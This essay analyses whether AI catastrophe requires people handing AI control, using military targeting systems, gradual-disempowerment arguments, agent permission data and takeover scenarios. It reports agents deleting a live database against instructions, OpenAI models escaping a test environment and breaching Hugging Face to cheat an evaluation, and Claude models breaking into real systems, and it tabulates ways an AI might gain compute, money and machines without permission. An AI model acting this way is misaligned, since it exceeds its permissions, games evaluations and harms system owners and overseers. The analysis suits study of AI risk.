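In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* reported that the Israeli military had used an AI system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. Its sources were six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. Some said officers had spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. They said the military knew that about 10% of the names were wrong, which would be up to about 3,700 people.

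The Israeli military denied this. It said that it does not use AI to identify militants, that Lavender is a database for comparing intelligence sources, and that analysts must examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post investigation, think the reports that reviews took seconds were "likely incorrect". In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had decided to accept.

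Outsiders can't settle this without records of how long officers spent on each case, and the military has not published any. But even in the account that Kahn and colleagues prefer, the machine has a large role. A commander sets a confidence threshold once, and the system applies it to thousands of people. If nobody looks closely at the individual cases, the threshold and the data determine who becomes a target.

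The United States used AI on a larger scale in its war with Iran. The Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the Pentagon, combines satellite images, radar data and intelligence reports in one program. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Maven can suggest targets and that staff can plan a strike by clicking and dragging. Kahn and colleagues report that before the war, an Army unit with 20 people using Maven had matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that needed more than 2,000. In the first 24 hours of the Iran war, Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets, which CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before.

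That averages about one target every 86 seconds. Many teams worked at once, and planners had selected many of the targets long before, so the average doesn't show how long anyone took to approve a strike. But Steven Feldstein, a former US official, says in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that the time operators have to review such targets is "exceedingly small" and that mistakes will follow.

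On February 28, the first day of the war, a strike hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Other counts differ. A UN mission, for example, reported 157 deaths. The site had once been part of a military compound, and American records still listed it as a target.

Reports disagree about AI's role. In March, Albergotti's sources blamed people. They said the compound had probably been on a list that analysts had built over decades, and that the analysts had missed new walls and a separate entrance visible in satellite images. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since an internet search could have revealed the school. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a later Los Angeles Times report that an analyst had in fact noticed changes at the site years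 earlier, but that others missed the note and the military's systems did not share it.

In September, IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) relayed reports that an unreleased Pentagon review blamed outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm, and reliance on Palantir's system. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). By November 26 the Pentagon had not released its findings.

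These accounts can be reconciled. People failed to update a record, Maven may have turned that record into a recommendation, and the people who reviewed the recommendation probably relied on the same record. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believes a human made the final decision. He is very likely right about who had formal authority, but a person who approves a target based on the same outdated record that produced it is not checking it independently.

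The reports also don't establish that automation bias caused the strike. To show that, investigators would need to find that reviewers had reason to doubt the target and trusted Maven anyway. Press accounts mention ignored warnings but don't identify who saw them. The same officers might have approved the same target from a paper list. Keating considers AI's role less important than the outdated information and the Pentagon's loosening of rules meant to protect civilians. Minab does show that human approval, in a campaign moving this fast, failed to catch a mistake that public information could have exposed.

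### Whether training and better procedures help

Critics of the films could accept all this and reply that automation bias is an ordinary safety problem, which armed forces can reduce with training, slower procedures and better displays. By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had at least endorsed a declaration on military AI that calls for training to reduce automation bias.

The West Point experiment is the best evidence that training helps. The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did, and they paid attention to how reliable the adviser was supposed to be. They changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when they read that the adviser had been tested extensively, and in 4.6% when they read that it was still being tested. The public hardly distinguished between the two.

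But the cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point. They were also much better at the task, with 77% correct in the practice rounds against 52% for the public, and they took the survey three years later. Their knowledge of AI did not predict their mistakes after Kahn and colleagues controlled for the other differences. The training may have helped, or the academy may attract people who are harder to sway, and Kahn and colleagues say they can't prove which. The experiment also covered only errors of commission, so it offers no evidence that training helps officers notice what a machine has missed.

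In both aircraft experiments, people gave their own answer before they saw the advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research showing that this order reduces over-reliance. Answering first gives people a view to defend and makes any disagreement obvious. A program like Maven can present its suggestion first, so error rates in that kind of work may be higher than the low rates at West Point. Armed forces could ask reviewers for their own judgement before showing them the machine's, which is practical for a few dozen targets a day but much harder for a thousand.

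Displays that explain the machine's reasoning have a mixed record. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can make people rely on a machine more, but that they help when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the whole task. *AI Consilium* describes a 2023 experiment in which deliberately biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, even when they were shown a visual explanation. A more useful display for a targeting officer might show the date of the latest photograph and link to public records, so that the officer has something to check.

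Extra time seems to help less than one might expect. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, pathologists abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one about 7% of the time with or without time pressure, although their errors were larger when they had to hurry. This result is only suggestive because the study used so few cases. Messmer argues that AI early-warning systems could recognise an attack sooner and so give leaders longer to decide and to calm a crisis. The extra time would help only if leaders used it to question the warning.

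After Minab, US Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Using AI this way is a sensible response to a stale database, since software can compare old and new photographs of far more sites than analysts can. But it also gives reviewers another machine to trust, and they might stop looking for changes that the software hasn't flagged, which would be an error of omission.

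Lawfare argues that the US military already has the tools to use AI responsibly and lacks only the institutional commitment. The reported cuts to civilian-harm staff fit that view. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that whether a person or a machine decides matters less than "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". Armed forces that study their strikes can find out how often reviewers miss a machine's mistakes and correct their procedures. For a nuclear launch, they would have to rely on drills and false alarms, because waiting to learn from a real mistake would be too dangerous.

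## How control passes to AI in many small steps

An army that would never let a computer launch its missiles may still let one write its software, order its fuel and schedule its repairs. Each of these decisions saves money, and none looks like the moment when Colossus takes charge. The main reply to the films' critics starts from the idea that many sensible delegations can add up to the same result as a single foolish decision like connecting Skynet.

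The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that wants the world to stop building more powerful AI before it becomes uncontrollable, argues this at length in *Takeover Not Required*. The essay predicts that people will "hand over the keys, willingly and enthusiastically" to AI systems that run the economy and infrastructure, and will miss any chance to take them back. It deliberately leaves out how an AI might come to have goals that conflict with ours. If the argument works, it explains how a dangerous AI could get power over critical systems, but gives no reason to expect that the AI would be dangerous.

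### Why each step pays

In 2016 Google used an AI from its DeepMind laboratory to cut its server-cooling energy by 40%. MIRI gives this as an early example of a delegation that was simply useful, and Google's next step fits the argument even better. At first the AI only recommended settings, and operators decided whether to apply them. The operators found this too much work, and by 2018 Google had let the AI adjust the cooling itself. The operators kept limits on what it could do and could switch back to manual control at any time.

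MIRI also describes a mistaken forecast by early AI safety researchers, who used to argue about how tightly developers would confine a powerful model. They accepted that most laboratories might not cut it off from every network, but assumed that nobody would be reckless enough to give it free access to the open internet. Developers now train models on vast amounts of text from the internet and let them write and run code, often with little supervision. Customers connect the models to every tool and database they have.

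Critics who say that nobody would connect a computer to the missiles are making the same kind of prediction as the researchers who expected developers to keep AI off the internet. Those researchers worried about AI more than almost anyone, and they still overestimated how cautious other people would be. But MIRI doesn't say who made the forecast or when, and the researchers were thinking of an early superintelligence. Giving a much weaker model internet access is less reckless, so developers haven't yet faced the choice in the forecast. MIRI answers that no clear line separates today's models from a superintelligence, so developers may never reach a point where they obviously have to change their habits.

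People also tend to give the most work to the best model they can afford. MIRI expects that a future system powerful enough to threaten humanity would already be running much of the economy, because the abilities that make it a threat would also make it the most useful system available. This argument is less convincing if many companies' models stay about equally good at different things, which MIRI admits could happen.

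### What a firm gives up by checking

Usefulness explains why people adopt a system, but not why they would stop checking it. For that, MIRI imagines two investment firms that use equally good AIs to choose trades. One has a team that studies each recommendation before acting on it, and the other follows its AI blindly. MIRI gives no figures, so these are invented:

| | Reviews every trade | Follows the AI blindly |
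|---|---|---|
| Trades per day | 40 | 400 |
| Profit per trade | $120 | $100 |
| Profit per day | $4,800 | $40,000 |

The careful firm makes better trades but earns $35,200 a day less, even before it pays the reviewers. Review raises profit only if it prevents expected losses greater than that.

Suppose that trading without review carries a 1 in 1,000 chance each day of a $50 million disaster that the reviewers would have prevented. The expected loss is $50,000 a day, so a firm that would bear all of it should keep the reviewers. But suppose the firm would go bankrupt after losing $10 million, leaving its lenders and other traders to bear the remaining $40 million. The firm's expected loss is then only $10,000 a day, so it profits from dropping the review even though doing so is harmful overall.

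The firm's rivals may not see the danger for a long time. With those odds, the firm has about a 61% chance of avoiding the disaster for 500 trading days, or roughly two years. If it does, it will have earned $17.6 million more than the careful firm by then.

MIRI concludes that rivals who "throw caution to the wind" will thoroughly outcompete anyone who insists on understanding their AI. That is too strong as a general rule, because the example comes from trading, where speed matters more than almost anything else. A company that builds power stations makes a few large decisions a year and loses little by spending a week on each. Even a trading firm could review only its largest trades, or set automatic limits on what it can lose in an hour.

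A regulator can also require such limits of every firm, so that no firm loses business by being careful, but this works only if firms follow the rule. American regulators adopted such a rule for brokers in 2010. Two years later, faulty trading software at Knight Capital, which was subject to the rule, lost the firm more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. The regulators found that the firm's controls had been inadequate.

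### Why it gets harder to go back

MIRI imagines a hospital that adopts an AI and goes from saving 100 lives a week to saving 200. If the hospital later proposed to remove the AI, people would see this as letting 100 patients die every week, not as a return to an acceptable past. The better the system works, the harder it is to argue that it should be removed because of a danger that hasn't appeared yet.

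People may also dismantle what they would need to manage without AI. Fortune (2026) reports that several teams at OpenAI have stopped holding office hours to help researchers with technical problems, because agents now handle much of that work. OpenAI could easily bring office hours back, but a hospital that had stopped training people to read scans would need years to recover the skill.

Critics often say that if an AI went wrong, we could just shut it all down. MIRI calls this a "fabricated option", meaning something physically possible that nobody should expect to happen. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the American government considered cutting off electricity nationwide for two minutes as a tribute. Opponents said this would cost tens of millions of dollars and put lives at risk, and President Hoover settled for asking people to dim their lights for a minute. MIRI thinks Americans already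 depend on AI about as much as they depended on electricity then.

Edison's death is a weak test, since nobody stood to gain much from the blackout. In the spring of 2020, governments across most of the world closed schools, shops and borders within weeks to slow Covid-19, which was far more disruptive than a short power cut. People can evidently agree to enormous disruption when they believe in the danger. But by then patients were filling hospitals in Italy. MIRI fears that experts will still be disputing the threat from AI when the time comes to act, and the Covid response is less reassuring about a case like that.

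### Losing influence without a betrayal

MIRI worries about an AI with dangerous goals that eventually uses the power people gave it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control permanently even if no AI ever plots against them.

Kulveit and colleagues begin by asking why markets and governments serve ordinary people at all. People steer both on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy, but the paper argues that a less visible reason matters more: these systems can't run without people. About 60% of US output has gone to paying for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it, so companies do well by making what people want. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator has to worry that soldiers will refuse to fire on a crowd, as missile crews in *WarGames* refused to turn their keys.

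If AI does most of the work, the need for people shrinks. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them, and automated police would not disobey. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to "rentier states", which live on oil money and depend less on taxpayers. Elections might continue, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. Voters would keep formal authority over the government but would no longer influence its decisions.

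Kulveit and colleagues argue that if the state responded by taxing AI companies and sharing out the money, citizens would come to depend on the state for their income at the same time as the state stopped depending on them. In the milder outcome they describe, people stay comfortable but no longer direct the economy. In the harsher one, AI systems outcompete people for land and energy until many people can't afford necessities.

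The comparison with oil states is useful but inconclusive. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions may survive even when a government doesn't depend on its taxpayers. But Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals, courts and army, and Kulveit and colleagues ask what would happen if a government no longer needed its citizens for such work.

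### A story that shows the handover

*AI 2027*, the scenario that Pinker attacked, shows control passing to AI in much more detail than the films do. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published it with Scott Alexander and three others in April 2025. In it, an American company called OpenBrain uses AI agents to speed up its own research. Each generation of agents helps build the next, until the human researchers can barely follow the work. The researchers then find evidence that the newest model is deceiving them, and a committee has to decide whether to keep using it while a Chinese competitor is close behind.

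In the darker ending, which leads to the extermination Pinker found implausible, the committee carries on, and the government and the armed forces come to rely on the next model. In the other ending, the committee slows down and people keep control. So even here the outcome depends on one large decision as well as many small ones. The decision to carry on is believable because the committee fears falling behind, as the Soviets do in *Dr. Strangelove*, and because it already depends on the machine.

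*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) is the AI Futures Project's comparison of its own scenario's first year with actual events. Progress on quantitative measures ran at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, and most of the other predictions were on schedule. The scenario predicted a top score of 85% on a standard programming test by mid-2025, but the actual top score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue slightly beat the forecast. The leading companies were up to two months apart, rather than three to nine as in the scenario, which would leave a cautious company less room to slow down.

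At that pace, AI would advance from automated programming to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. The story sets this advance in 2027. The group's own model, which allows for slower growth in computing power and staff, put it between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The group was grading itself, but an outsider who had doubted the scenario was also impressed. Forecasters at FutureSearch had found it far-fetched and expected slower progress. A year later, one of them wrote that many specific predictions seemed "scarily close" to reality. Three of the scenario's authors had moved their forecasts later during 2025, closer to FutureSearch's, and two of them moved theirs earlier again in early 2026.

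This record supports the forecasts about technology and business. It doesn't test whether people would give an AI decisive power, which matters most to the films' critics, because nobody in the story does so in 2025.

### What people have let agents do so far

The best evidence about delegation to AI comes from programmers, who use AI agents more than almost anyone else. Anthropic reports that the share of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub with agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025, and that users of its agent, Claude Code, average 20 hours a week with it.

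Claude Code used to ask permission by default before taking actions such as running a command that could change files. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off, and 62% of users had at some point switched off the checks or told the program not to ask again about certain commands.

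Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the 97% doesn't prove that users were careless. To test how carefully people check commands, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on programming tasks and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were working in a practice environment and had nothing to lose, so programmers may protect their real projects better. Users also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them before starting work, which suggests that they pay attention when a question seems important.

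In August 2026 Anthropic changed the default for most subscribers so that an automated checker reviews each action and blocks those it judges dangerous. In tests it blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the human testers caught only six that it missed. By these figures, keeping the human check as well would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The officials in *WarGames* replaced missile crews that too often refused to launch. Anthropic replaced its users' approvals with an automated checker because users approved almost everything. Anthropic profits from the change, since business-plan customers who use the new mode complete about 25% more code changes, but its evidence that the checker is safer than a bored human looks fairly good. The change still handed over control, but it is hard to call that decision stupid. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes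 to live systems themselves.

Experience seems to make people delegate more. The Decoder describes an earlier Anthropic study in which new users let Claude Code act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, 9% of the time compared with 5%. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching for trouble.

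Agents with broad permissions have done damage. In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted the live database of the investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it to change nothing. Lemkin later recovered the data. Anthropic re-examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting records from a live database, in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated checker. Because the sample included only flagged sessions and an AI graded them, the percentages don't show how common such damage is overall. Inside Anthropic, the checker stopped an agent that was about to destroy training runs on hundreds of AI chips.

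Deleting a database is far less harmful than disabling a society, and The Decoder reported in February 2026 that agents barely existed outside software development. But industry and government have given AI control in individual cases. In 2022 the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR let an AI run part of a chemical plant for 35 days, and the plant later adopted it for regular use. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella as a minister and said it would take over decisions on public contracts. The decree made Rama responsible for Diella, so a person kept formal authority.

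AI research is probably where delegation has gone furthest in work that could matter to everyone, and it is where humans start to lose control in *AI 2027*. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report from November, measures how much of this work its agents do. In October, the agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Researchers chose which tasks to give them, so the figure isn't a share of all research. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the results were uneven. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring model training, but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

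### Is the mechanism too vague?

These figures don't explain how approving too many commands leads to the end of human control. Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that accounts of gradual disempowerment never explain this well enough either. Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse. Their society slides towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition", whereas real people who lose work or status organise and fight back. Jedlička also doubts that people everywhere would lose control in the same way, since the European Union, for example, regulates AI more strictly than the United States does.

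Jedlička's best example is the 2023 strike by American screenwriters, who won limits on how studios may use AI. The Luddites, who smashed textile machines in 1811 and 1812, are a less encouraging example. As Jedlička admits, the direct effects of such revolts often did not last, and the factories kept their machines.

Kulveit and colleagues also expect resistance, but they expect companies that profit from AI to weaken it by spending some of the money on changing laws and public opinion. Both sides expect a struggle but disagree about who would win, and nobody has good evidence on that yet.

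*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) sets out one version of the mechanism as a flowchart. AI becomes capable and spreads through the economy, people lose their jobs, and eventually they can't afford what they need to survive. This precision makes the argument easier to attack. For instance, the last step fails if governments provide people with an income, and Kulveit and colleagues would then have to show that governments would stop paying.

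### Taking control back

Organisations sometimes reverse their use of AI, although MIRI writes that in practice "it's never acceptable to go backwards". In 2024 McDonald's ended a trial in which an AI took orders at more than 100 American drive-throughs. The Swedish payments company Klarna said that its AI assistant did the work of 700 customer-service agents, but in 2025 the company began hiring people again after its chief executive admitted that quality had suffered. The property company Zillow stopped buying houses in 2021 because its pricing algorithm couldn't predict their value well enough, and cut about a quarter of its staff.

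These cases refute MIRI's sentence as written, but not most of its argument. The systems had disappointed their owners, who lost money or customers by keeping them, whereas MIRI is worried about a system that performs superbly until it is too late. McDonald's and Klarna could also easily find people to take an order or answer a complaint.

Governments can take much longer to stop using a faulty system when its mistakes fall on other people. In 2016 Australia began using an automated scheme, later nicknamed Robodebt, to calculate how much welfare recipients owed the state. The scheme used a crude calculation, not AI, and it turned out to be unlawful. Complaints were in the news within months, yet the government relied on the method until late 2019 and then had to refund about 470,000 debts. Officials had the formal authority to stop at any time but, like the trading firm that could pass on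 most of its losses, they had little reason to do so.

Engineers raise a stronger objection about regulated industries. A chemical plant normally has safety equipment that is independent of the software running the process. If the pressure in a vessel rises too high, a separate system closes the valves, regardless of the main computer's commands. An AI that optimises the plant can waste money or ruin a batch, but to cause an explosion it would also have to defeat the safety equipment. Critics are right that films usually leave this equipment out.

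The protection works because a chemical plant can be made safe by shutting it down, whereas shutting down a power grid or a payment network is itself the disaster to avoid. Staff would need to keep such a system running without AI for several days, and an organisation can't know whether they could unless it practises. Operators who have spent years supervising a reliable machine may have lost the skill, and they are also subject to the automation bias that pilots and officers show.

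### Is relying on AI the same as losing control?

A critic can fairly say that 97% approval rates and automated research show reliance on AI rather than a loss of control. People depend completely on electricity without thinking that it governs them, and they depend on surgeons and pilots without surrendering their freedom. According to Fortune, OpenAI said in September 2026 that people still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to release a system. More than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

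MIRI's own essay supports the critic here by pointing out that AI makes it cheaper to switch software, because the AI can convert the data. A company that distrusts its current model could therefore replace it quickly, but probably with another model. A society might be able to stop using any particular AI and still be unable to manage without one, which would be a problem if all the good ones had the same fault.

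The comparison with electricity also fails because electricity doesn't make choices. OpenAI's researchers decide which results to pursue, but agents increasingly run the experiments and monitor the training that produces those results. The researchers have functional control if they would notice when an agent made an important mistake. A count of interventions can't establish that, because it may include answers to agents' questions as well as mistakes that people caught.

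## Whether an AI would have to be given control at all

The first premise of the critics' argument is that an AI can cause a catastrophe only if people give it control. People did give AI control, even if gradually, when Google let an AI adjust its cooling systems and when programmers stopped approving their agents' commands. The Entity in the *Mission: Impossible* films is a fictional counterexample to the premise.

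Pinker calls an AI without human cooperation an "impotent brain in a vat". To improve itself, it would have to build faster processors, the infrastructure that supplies it, and the robotic parts that connect it to the world. He considers all this impossible unless the people it was going to harm "worked to give it control" of much of the world's machinery.

Cooperating with someone doesn't require giving them control, but Pinker moves from cooperation to control as though they were the same thing. A courier who delivers a parcel cooperates with the sender, but doesn't give the sender control of the van and may not know what is in the parcel. People might likewise help an AI without ever deciding to give it any power, and might not know that they were dealing with an AI.

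Pinker is also describing an AI that is trying to grow. An AI that only did damage would need much less, since it wouldn't have to build a chip factory to black out a country. But to outlast the blackout, it would need electricity and somebody to repair the power lines. So the requirements he lists are a more serious obstacle to a takeover, in which AI systems hold decisive power that people can't take back, than to a catastrophe.

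### What an AI could get without permission

An AI would need computing power, money and some way of acting on the physical world. It could in principle get each of these by permission, through a helper or by breaking in:

| What it needs | Someone grants control | Someone helps, deceived or paid | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Its developer runs it in a data centre | A person rents servers in their own name | It breaks into other people's servers |
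| Money | A firm lets it trade or pay bills | A person opens an account for it | It steals |
| Existing machines | A factory lets it run the equipment | A contractor runs the equipment to order | It breaks into machines on a network |
| New weapons or factories | A government puts it in charge of a project | Many suppliers and workers help, probably for years | Hard to imagine without much better robots |

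The entries in the last column become less believable further down the table. An intruder can copy software in seconds, but can't copy a factory. It can also break into only the systems that a network reaches. An AI that got into the computers of an American missile launch centre would still need two officers to turn their keys, so it would have to deceive people as well.

The argument about human helpers is harder for critics to dismiss. Holden Karnofsky, who has written about how AI systems might defeat humanity, suggests that human allies could rent servers and buy property for them, so the authorities would see only a human owner. None of these allies would be making the decision critics find so implausible in the films, which is to give an AI control.

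### The argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book that the fatal decision is to build the machine in the first place. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a hostile review, sets out their case roughly like this:

1. Humans succeed through intelligence, which is the work of predicting the world and steering it.
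2. Computers will surpass us. They run faster than brains and forget nothing, and they can make copies of themselves and redesign themselves.
3. Developers grow AI systems through training instead of programming them line by line, so they can't fully specify the systems' goals.
4. A superintelligent AI whose goals differ even slightly from human values will pursue those goals relentlessly, and will eliminate us when we interfere.

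This argument still depends on several human decisions, although nobody in it connects a computer to the missiles. A company has to build an AI whose goals it can't fully specify, and keep it running. Somebody has to give the AI a connection to the outside world, or leave one open. Governments that could stop the company have to let it carry on.

Yudkowsky and Soares want to change the first and last of these decisions. They propose that governments monitor powerful computers, ban anyone from owning more than eight of the best AI chips without oversight, and destroy rogue data centres, with air strikes if necessary. Pinker also advised against building a Doomsday Computer, but its builders would almost certainly know what they were making, whereas the builders in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument think they are making a useful product. Leading companies are trying to build superintelligence,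 so it is much harder to say that nobody would build such a product.

The argument has a gap between its third and fourth steps, because an AI with the wrong goals would still need the means to eliminate anyone. In an earlier essay, Yudkowsky sketched one way it might get them. The AI would order biological material over the internet and bribe or persuade someone unaware that an AI was involved to do the laboratory work. This would eventually produce microscopic machines that spread around the world and killed everyone. The people who sold the material and did the work would contribute to the disaster, but none of them would hand over control of anything important.

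Skeptics, including some who worry about AI, reply that such stories treat intelligence as a substitute for time and equipment. The F-35 fighter took about 15 years to go from first designs to large-scale production. A chip factory costs billions of dollars. A new weapon would need repeated tests, because no simulation is good enough to guarantee that it works the first time. The skeptics add that the number of scientific papers published each year has grown more than a hundredfold in about seventy years, but progress has not obviously accelerated, so more thinking may not make science much faster.

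AI's recent proofs have weakened the last point for mathematics, but mathematicians don't have to wait for slow physical processes such as cell growth. The point about equipment and testing still seems right for laboratory science, although nobody knows how much time a very capable AI could save by choosing better experiments.

Long projects also need many helpers, and any of them might become suspicious. Suppose each helper independently has a 2% chance of noticing something wrong and raising the alarm. The chance that none of them does is 0.98^*n* for *n* helpers, which is about 82% for 10 helpers but less than 2% for 200. This is why a plot that needs one laboratory worker is easier to hide than one that needs an arms industry. The 2% is invented, however, and a helper whose job looks ordinary may have nothing to notice. Somebody also has to believe the alarm.

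Skeptics also doubt that an AI could win people's loyalty. Napoleon and Genghis Khan won followers partly through personal presence, which an AI would lack if it could communicate only by text or video. If it relied on a human front man, it would depend on him, and governments could freeze its accounts. This is a good objection to an AI commanding an army, but it matters less if the AI needs only a single task done, since a contractor can do that for the fee without being loyal.

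### Whether prediction gives an AI the power to act

Reason makes the more basic objection that Yudkowsky and Soares build their conclusion into their definition of intelligence, which includes both predicting and steering. An economist can understand markets without directing them, and Google Maps can predict how long a journey will take but can't clear the traffic. According to the review, large language models only predict, and "have no ability to act in the world".

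The objection to the definition is fair. Steering takes access as well as skill, since even a skilled driver needs a car. Even if an AI had more skill than any human, Yudkowsky and Soares would still have to explain how it got access.

The claim about language models is wrong about AI in 2026, because agents built on these models act all the time. The review includes a reply to this objection, which is that the parts of an agent that set goals, plan and act are traditional software that people design and can understand. People do write the software that connects a model to its tools, but the trained model now does much of the planning. Events in the summer of 2026 provided strong evidence of this.

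On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reports that the models did this to cheat on an evaluation. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) adds that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and breached OpenAI's internal systems.

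Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into real systems, belonging to three organisations in all. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), each model was told to find a hidden piece of information but not how to do it, so the models worked out their own methods. Axios reports that Meta has disclosed similar break-ins during testing.

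### What the break-ins show about consent

The owners of these systems had not agreed to the access, and the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time of its announcement had not noticed the intrusion. So an AI can get access to computers and data without the owners' permission, at least briefly and on a small scale.

However, the companies that ran the tests contributed a great deal to these incidents. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks and had made them less likely to refuse such work, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing* (2026). Anthropic told its models to break into a machine and ran them without the safeguards it adds for customers. It also told them they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a contractor had left the connection open, so they didn't have to break out of anything.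 The earliest incidents happened in April, but nobody at the company found them until July.

None of this was an attempt at takeover. OpenAI's models wanted a better test result, and Anthropic saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own. Its newest model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, although an older one carried on after recognising this. No Claude model copied itself out of the company's control. One tried to get money to pay for a phone number, which is far less than an AI would need to finance an arms industry. It failed and found a way to manage without the number.

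The incidents also partly support another of Reason's arguments, that markets, societies and other complex systems would react to an AI and constrain it. An outside service's automatic defences removed harmful code that one Claude model had put online, but this took about an hour, and by then 15 real systems had run the code.

On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. These could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission confirmed only that it had asked for information and was assessing the replies. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales, but the Act exempts research, and lawyers dispute whether it covers these cases, according to *‘AI must remain under human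 direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

An unnamed Commission official said the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing but could do so once a model got out and affected the European market, according to a Taiwanese report, *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家* (黃, 2026). By early December, the Commission had not found either company in breach. If it does bring a case, the fault may be poor risk assessment, which is a different mistake from deciding to put a machine in charge.

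### How much people still contribute

Whether the first premise is true depends on what "give it control" means. If it means that someone authorized to do so grants the AI control of a system, the break-ins show that an AI can sometimes gain control without permission. They don't show that it could gain control of a power grid this way, or keep it. But a critic who says it couldn't is making a claim about computer security, which the good sense of officials isn't enough to support.

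The critic could use a looser meaning, in which people "give" an AI control whenever they build it, run it, leave a connection open or fail to check what it has done. The first premise is then almost certainly true, since no AI can exist unless people build and run it. But the second premise, that competent people would not do these things, is false, because some of the world's most capable AI companies did them in 2026. The argument works only if both premises are true under the same meaning, and they aren't under either of these.

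Pinker is still right that people's contributions matter, because people can withhold them. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first suspicious records. People would have many more chances to stop an AI that needed years of electricity, repairs and supplies, provided they noticed something was wrong.

People might also give an AI some of what it needed. Physical equipment is among the hardest things on Pinker's list for an AI to take, but people may connect it to AI agents simply because it is useful, as they did when they gave agents access to the internet. Anthropic is previewing a standard for AI agents that operate physical devices, and is offering it first to research laboratories and advanced manufacturers. The standard is meant to make such work safe, and the laboratories have good reasons to want it.

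## What films do to beliefs about AI risk

Someone whose only picture of an AI disaster is Skynet may look out for a general connecting a computer to the missiles and overlook an agent breaking into a company's servers. *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI* (Reynolds, 2023) quotes the AI researcher Timnit Gebru as saying that pop culture has "this huge power to shape peoples' thinking". People on both sides of the argument assume that films shape expectations, but they disagree about the result. In October 2023, LeCun said that films like *The Terminator* had conditioned the public to see superintelligent AI as a threat, according to Business Insider's *You're wrongly conditioned by sci-fi to believe robots want to kill humans* (2023). Others think that films make the subject seem ridiculous, so that anyone with a real warning seems to be describing a plot.

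LeCun's claim and the claim that films make warnings sound silly are both causal. The first implies that people would fear AI less if they had never seen such films, and the second implies that they would take the warnings more seriously.

### What surveys of viewers show

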